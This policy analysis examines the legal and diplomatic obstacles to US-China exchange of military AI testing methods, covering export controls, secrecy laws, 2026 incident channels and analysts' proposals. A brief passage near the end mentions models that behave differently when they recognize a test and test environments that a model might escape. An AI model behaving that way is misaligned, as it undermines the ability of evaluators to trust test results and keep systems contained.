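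Section 1201 covers only contacts between the US armed forces and the PLA. It would not apply to a civilian scientist from an American standards institute who met researchers from a Chinese university, though the secrecy and export rules still would.

### Handing over data, software or training

The thirty pages and the test pictures are technical data under the ITAR. The State Department has a policy of denying exports of weapons and related services to eight countries, including China, according to the regulation's text at FindLaw. An application to send the pictures to the Chinese navy would therefore fail unless a senior government official intervened.

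In 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, the United States suspended military contacts with China and imposed sanctions on arms sales. The Clinton administration renewed the contacts in 1993, but they never became as close as they had been in the 1980s, when the United States sold China weapons (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). Congress wrote the suspension of arms export licences into law in 1990, so the State Department couldn't lift it just by changing its policy. The president can lift it by reporting to Congress that this is in the national interest, and presidents did so for individual American satellites due to be launched on Chinese rockets.

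One of those launches is the closest precedent for sharing failure analysis with China. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after lift-off. Insurers wanted independent experts to review the Chinese investigation. A committee led by a Loral executive did so, and its findings reached the Chinese without a licence. The committee wanted to make the next launch safer, but making a rocket more reliable for satellites may also make it more reliable for warheads. The US government treated the advice as an unlicensed defence service, and in 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement.

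A "defence service" under the ITAR includes training foreign forces and helping foreigners to test a weapon, even if the helper uses only public information. Even if the Navy posted its ten pages online, a contractor could commit a crime by helping Chinese engineers apply them to their own drone. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The rule therefore restricts hands-on help, which is the main way to pass on tacit knowledge.

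Software made for civilian use comes under the EAR instead. If a program for testing ferry detectors is already public, anyone may send it to China. If it isn't, the military end-use controls may apply. In 2025, these required a licence for listed kinds of software and technology when the exporter knew that the Chinese military would use them, and officials applied a presumption of refusal. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and exporters need a licence to send them anything under the EAR. The list includes China's National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers wrote some of the published reviews of robustness.

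A determined president could probably get sharing approved under these rules. Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 126* lists ITAR sections titled "Exceptions" and "Transfers by or for the United States Government". The first lets the State Department set a rule aside when this is in the government's interest. The president would also need a national-interest report for the Tiananmen sanctions, a favourable judgement from the Secretary of Defense under section 1201, and an exception for whatever remained classified. Any one of several departments could delay this for months, and Congress would hear of it.

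### What a Chinese officer may say in reply

A Chinese officer would need permission to respond to the American presentation. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers the activities of the armed forces and leaves the detailed rules for the PLA to the Central Military Commission, which commands it. The revision also added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A Chinese drone's error rate would almost certainly be secret, but it is less clear whether an officer could mention that his testers avoid testing at dusk. Even a document not marked secret may be dangerous to share, because the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law covers documents and data that merely concern national security.

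A Chinese officer who illegally gives military secrets to foreigners faces at least five years in prison, and in serious cases a death sentence. Nobody is likely to punish him for saying too little, so his safest choice is to read out a text his superiors have approved. An American who had hoped for a conversation might conclude that the Chinese navy doesn't test its drones, much as NSCAI inferred weak procedures from secrecy. The Americans would learn more if they sent a few specific questions two months ahead, so that the officer had time to get answers cleared.

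China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, so it matters more to Chinese companies and universities that hold test pictures than to the military. If the government classes those pictures as "important data", the holder must pass a security assessment before sending them abroad.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 is the counterpart of the American rules on the third and fourth routes. It covers military products, dual-use goods, and related services and technical data. It applies when a controlled item leaves China and also when a Chinese citizen gives one to a foreigner. In December 2024 the Chinese Commerce Ministry used the law to ban exports of controlled dual-use items to American military users. In November 2025 the ministry suspended that order's ban on sending certain minerals to the United States but kept the ban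 on military users. A Chinese laboratory therefore couldn't give the US Navy a program for testing drones if the program was a controlled item.

The US Navy might not be able to use a trained Chinese filter even if China offered one. Section 1532 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and companies linked to DeepSeek's funder. Two summaries disagree about how much further the act goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban that also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reads the act as telling the Secretary only to consider restricting other companies based in adversary nations. On either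 reading, a Pentagon tester would need legal advice before starting technical work on the filter. A written method contains no AI system, so section 1532 is much less of an obstacle to learning from Chinese practice than to installing Chinese tools.

Both countries' laws therefore restrict published material least and software and training most. In a meeting, an American can repeat anything the US government has published without seeking approval, but a Chinese officer may need approval even to repeat published material, which makes an equal exchange hard to arrange. Exchanging written texts on the same day, each cleared at home beforehand, would suit both systems better than an open discussion.

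### Would a narrow exemption work?

American officials could already share some of the most useful material that is safe to share, such as a list of test conditions, by publishing it and then explaining it. An exemption would mainly remove their uncertainty. An official who can point to a clause permitting an exchange is less likely to cancel it for fear of later criticism from a congressional committee.

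The Commerce Department has made a similar exemption before. When it put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American firms stopped participating fully in technical standards meetings because they feared that speaking in front of Huawei's engineers would break the law. The department later exempted certain technology that people release for standards work if they intend to publish the resulting standard, even when a listed company is present. The exemption is in section 734.10 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "Patents and standards-related activity".

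A safety exemption could work in much the same way. It might cover exchanges between officials about preventing unintended attacks, limited to documents that the Defense, State and Commerce departments had approved in advance. The exchanges could cover definitions, test conditions, statistical methods, ways of testing operators, and notices of accidents. The exemption would exclude military images, error rates for particular conditions, deceptions that work, and help with any particular weapon. Congress could add these exchanges to the search-and-rescue exception in section 1201, require a yearly report on what was shared, and let the exemption expire after three years unless Congress voted to renew it.

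An obvious objection is that nobody could enforce the boundary, because discussing any permitted topic leads to questions about a forbidden one. If an officer explains why his navy tests at dusk, his counterparts will ask how much worse the system performs then, and his hesitation may give them an answer.

Approving documents in advance deals with part of this, because reviewers can check a text much more easily than a conversation. Speakers would have to decline any question the text doesn't answer, even a harmless one, so that a refusal reveals nothing. But this rule would make the meetings a poor way to pass on tacit knowledge.

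If reviewers wrongly approve one item in 50, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent for ten items and 70 per cent for 60. An exemption would therefore need a limit on volume as well as on subject. Someone would also have to read everything already shared before approving more, since several harmless items can reveal a secret together. With those limits, the boundary seems no harder to police than the "inappropriate exposure" standard, which the Pentagon has worked with since 1999. The objection is much stronger for software and training, because a teacher can't get every sentence approved.

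Congress, by contrast, used the 2026 act to extend a limit on Pentagon funding for fundamental research when a researcher receives support from a foreign institution on a Pentagon watch list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. The limit dates from the 2025 act, and section 224 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would extend it again. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reports that efforts to counter Beijing feature prominently in both chambers' plans for 2027.

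Talks with China have some support in Congress. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for such a dialogue in November 2026. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party, like Americans, does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities. But his example was civilian, and a member of Congress can favour dialogue without voting to relax a law on contacts with the PLA.

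The House version of the 2027 bill, which passed by 219 votes to 206 in July, would set up a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would be domestic, but officials could use its records to prepare shareable accounts of failures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that in mid-October the bill still existed only in House and Senate committee versions.

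To begin sooner, a Secretary of Defense could issue written guidance stating that explaining an already published test method to Chinese officers is not "inappropriate exposure". This would achieve much of the exemption's purpose without a vote in Congress, but the next Secretary could quickly withdraw it.

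## How China has responded to offers of cooperation

China has agreed to talk with the United States about the risks of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. According to the United States, it has also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. But there is no public sign that China has agreed to exchange methods for testing weapons, or that the United States has offered any. Since 2024 the two governments have mostly dealt with civilian AI models and statements of principle, which would do little to prevent an accident such as one state's drone sinking another's patrol boat.

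### From a position paper to a dialogue

In a position paper of December 2021, China called for reliable technology and human control of weapons. It also warned, in a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, undermine mutual trust and escalate conflicts. Those risks are a reason to care about other countries' accidents, and the case for sharing safety methods starts from the same concern. But China addressed the paper to a UN conference, and a government that fears accidents may still prefer to prevent its own without foreign help.

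American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the meeting focused on military applications, but the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. They write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. This is an American account, and the Chinese side may have considered trade the more important subject. Even so, officials without technical expertise can't explain how a military tests its AI systems, however willing they are to help.

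In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each could therefore join the statement without revealing anything about its command system. The statement doesn't cover the software that informs the decision. A human could order a nuclear response to an attack that an AI early-warning system had falsely reported without violating the statement.

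After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. This concerns civilian AI that terrorists or criminals might misuse. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the governments.

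### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within a week, and after Xi's visit to Washington both governments announced the alert channel and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

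The White House said the United States and China had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference could matter for weapons. A recognition model that confuses patrol boats with missile boats is AI, but few people would call it super intelligence, so an American official might reasonably doubt that the talks cover it.

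Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. A Chinese blogger writing in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that the sides had not settled who decides whether an incident threatens national security, and that China had not clearly named anyone to answer on its side. He thinks China insists on reciprocity because it doesn't want the United States to define the threshold alone.

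The same blogger suggests that the American military's false report about a Chinese cargo ship led to the channel. CNN published the story on 18 September, the talks took place two days later, and the agreement followed on the 26th. But according to Business Standard, negotiators had planned before the story appeared to discuss AI in New York, so CNN's report can't have put AI on the agenda. American officials had presumably known about the episode since the spring, and it may have influenced them privately. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

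The channel belongs to the economic side of the relationship. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, He and Bessent held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) separately lists a promise from the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. An accident with an armed drone could fall under either, so if A's navy lost control of one and wanted to warn B, it would first have to find out whether to contact finance officials or the military.

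### What came out of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The remark, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is the closest either government has come to announcing an exchange of test methods. It concerns models that companies release to customers. A navy could use some of the methods, such as repeating a task to see whether the answer changes, but it would have to work out its own way to test a camera in sea spray.

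Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by AI. VOA, a US government broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi's remarks, as the Chinese state news agency reported them, were more general. He said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

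Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should start without a human. The first version would require a person to take part in every decision by A's drone to fire, while the second would let A argue that sinking a patrol boat isn't a major operation. Under either version, A could say that it had complied because an operator on shore had a few seconds to object. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

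According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, and officials were preparing for it under the trade mechanism. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as forthcoming and proposed that later rounds discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December there was no public account of a result, or clear confirmation that the session had taken place, so the exchange of testing practices remains only Bessent's expectation.

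Defence officials meanwhile held separate talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that the two militaries were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but that disagreements within the American administration had slowed it. China had disclosed the memorandum after the September summit, so at least in this case Beijing doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle.

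| Contact | Who leads it | Subject | Bearing on tests of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Technical officials facing diplomats | AI risks, including military uses | No known exchange of methods |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The presidents | Human control of nuclear use | None |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Bessent and He | Risks and benefits, testing before release | Indirect, through civilian methods |
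| Incident channel, 2026 | Not fully settled | Serious AI incidents | None, unless notices include causes |
| Military talks, November 2026 | Defence officials | Crisis calls, unsafe encounters | A natural place for it, but not a reported topic |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The presidents | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

### What China wants from such talks

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission. Vice Premier He Lifeng can negotiate about tariffs and civilian AI models, but he has no authority to show anyone a Chinese navy test report. Agreement in the AI dialogue is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA would accept. According to War on the Rocks, China sees AI as a risk to the security of the Party and the regime as well as to international security. This probably makes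 "human control" attractive in Beijing, since a weapon that acts on its own is also outside the Party's control. Coded locks and the ability to recall a drone would serve the Party's interest in control, but letting an American inspector ask who in the chain of command can override them would not.

Chinese officials also have to consider what the Americans might learn from them. Business Standard reports that in August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic's Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping the limits on users' data. The accusation may have had partly commercial or political motives, but an official who repeats it could hardly recommend American software that processes images from the PLA's drones. Officials also have reason for caution because both sides collected intelligence from the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s.

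Equal status matters too. Bessent said in September that there should be more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". A Chinese negotiator who wants reciprocity would dislike being ranked second, and would dislike being taught by the Americans even more. An exchange in which each side presents one test method would be easier to accept than American lessons, even if the Americans expected to learn less from it than the Chinese. It would also be more honest, since an American AI error nearly put an armed party aboard a Chinese ship.

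According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. They also expect China to resist pressure to restrict its open models, because it would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety. Some Chinese partners may therefore be more interested in capabilities that the United States won't share than in testing advice that it might.

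China has continued the talks through several disputes. It attended the September meeting less than two weeks after American accusations that six Chinese companies had trained AI on the outputs of American models. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Xi still met Trump three days later. In 1999, by contrast, China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report. The current dialogue may be more durable because both sides have other business at the same meetings, or because neither side has had to do much so far.

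On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China, which had favoured broad multilateral rules, was moving towards the narrower American approach. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that in November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI. The Netherlands started the REAIM summits, and China declined to endorse the last two summit texts, but evidently not because it objected to working with the Dutch.

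A UN forum gives China more supporters and a say in the wording. But a method presented to every member state is in effect public, so the UN is a poor place to share anything sensitive. China's preference for the UN therefore suits norms, definitions and general test practices, while anything more detailed would need a smaller group of states.

### What Chinese officials and specialists say about reliability

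Defence Minister Dong Jun came close to proposing a form of sharing in September 2026 at the Xiangshan Forum, an international defence conference in Beijing. He urged countries to strengthen "risk assessment, experience sharing, and the establishment of rules and governance", and to hold security dialogues on AI. He was addressing the whole forum and did not offer to share any particular method. The Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, who ranked below a minister but was probably well placed to ask what experience China meant.

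Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, says that core technologies need not be shared. This matches the American proposals to keep model designs and training methods out of any exchange. Agreeing on what counts as core would be harder. Both sides would include the weights of a drone's recognition model, but they might disagree about a list of the conditions in which the model fails.

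Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes slowing AI development out of fear. He wants regulators to focus on making systems reliable and trustworthy, and to restrict only those that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He was discussing civilian AI, but his position would allow plenty of work on testing, which doesn't require anyone to stop building AI.

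The Chinese experts whose writings CSET analysed were fairly open about weaknesses in the PLA's testing. Their work would give a commander good reason to distrust a new drone until it had been properly tested. The writers may exaggerate, since researchers who want funding for testing need to argue that current testing is poor.

PLA commanders may have other priorities. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also said that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war are still lacking. American and Chinese officers could write some together, using fictional ships and software and starting with a patrol boat that has a new crane on its deck. This would reveal little and might show each side where the other expects problems.

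### Has China adopted foreign safety practice before?

China's record in civil aviation and nuclear power suggests that it can manage dangerous technology safely. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, that China has a remarkable safety record in both industries and often leads the world on their safety measures. While helping India improve its aviation safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model. This surprised Ding, because people who study dangerous technology usually expect better safety from countries with a free press and democratic institutions.

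He gives much of the credit to international industry associations. Nuclear operators founded one after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Members privately share information about incidents and performance, and the stronger ones pressure the weaker. The operator of a badly run power station will submit its figures if only its peers can see them, but might refuse if newspapers could. Airlines take part out of self-interest, because one company's crash makes passengers nervous about all of them.

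China copied only some US aviation safety practices. Fear of punishment kept Chinese aviation workers from reporting mistakes. Ding's research interviewees told him that instead of protecting people who report, as the United States had, China increased the punishment for failing to report and achieved equally rigorous reporting.

That solution works only if investigators often discover what people hide. Suppose a pilot who reports a mistake receives one unit of punishment. If investigators find half of all hidden mistakes, a penalty of just over two units for concealment is enough to make reporting the better choice. If they find only one in 50, the penalty has to exceed 50 units. Airliners carry recorders and are tracked by radar, so investigators often discover hidden mistakes. A drone operator who stops a mistaken attack at the last second may be the only person who knows about the mistake,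 so a navy that relied on punishment would need logs he couldn't erase.

A more basic limit of the comparison with military AI is that navies have less reason than airlines to help each other avoid accidents. One airline's crash hurts every airline's business, but navies don't share customers and may even welcome a rival's drone failure. Navies also have secrets that airlines don't. The civil aviation record is good evidence that Chinese institutions can learn foreign safety practices and adapt them to their own habits, but much weaker evidence that the PLA would want to learn from the US Navy. Private comparison among peers might still suit both countries' officers better than public criticism.

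### How much American analysts expect

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as wanting agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. But VOA reports that he has also said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

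Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants a way to manage crises, with red lines around threats including AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and "autonomous military escalation". His list is unusual in naming military AI. He also says that before an incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the two governments would have to agree on a threshold, and technical staff would have to run the line. After a military accident, the navy would likewise have to tell its own government, which it may be slow to do.

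Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating what it must disclose, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. His approach avoids the argument over disclosure thresholds, but it lets each side choose which failures to mention, so a state could report five harmless software faults and leave out the one that sank a boat.

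His colleague Melanie Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. She separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The sinking of the patrol boat doesn't fit neatly into either category, because A's drone was already in service and nobody meant it to attack. Chan suggests a test based on harm, such as the closure of a hospital by an accidental cyberattack. This test would cover the sinking without anyone having to establish A's intentions first.

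MacCarthy and Schonander think that both McGuire and Triolo ask too much. They want technical experts to meet regularly without bargaining, and would postpone red lines until there is more trust. Sheehan also hopes for something short of cooperation but better than unrestrained competition. He suggests discussing how to build test environments that a model can't escape, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognize a test. The second topic has a military use, since a navy would want to know whether an AI adviser that gives measured advice in tests would also do so in a crisis.

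The analysts disagree most about limits on AI, which sharing safety methods wouldn't require. Their modest proposals come closest to what sharing would need, because engineers who meet regularly can ask each other specific questions. But almost all the topics they suggest are civilian, and the people who test Chinese weapons might never attend. Involving them would take an extra step, perhaps adding a PLA tester to the Chinese delegation or a session on AI to the existing maritime talks.

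### Russia has older channels and less to talk about

The United States has more established channels for contact with Russia than with China. A 1987 agreement set up centres in Washington and Moscow to reduce nuclear risks, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' role to cyber crises. President Obama used the link between them in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. The governments could probably use the existing link to send notices about military AI.

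The United States has a dialogue with China on AI but no known equivalent with Russia. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times lists UN reform, nuclear risk and energy supplies among the topics of their joint statement, but not AI. Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi alone.

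Russia, like China, prefers UN talks to the REAIM summits, but it has been more hostile to outside standards. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, but it continued to notify the United States of missile launches. A notice that a drone is out of control resembles a launch notice, since both help to prevent a mistaken response. Test records would reveal far more about Russia's forces, and Moscow would have little reason to share them during a war in which its drones face Western-supplied defences every day.
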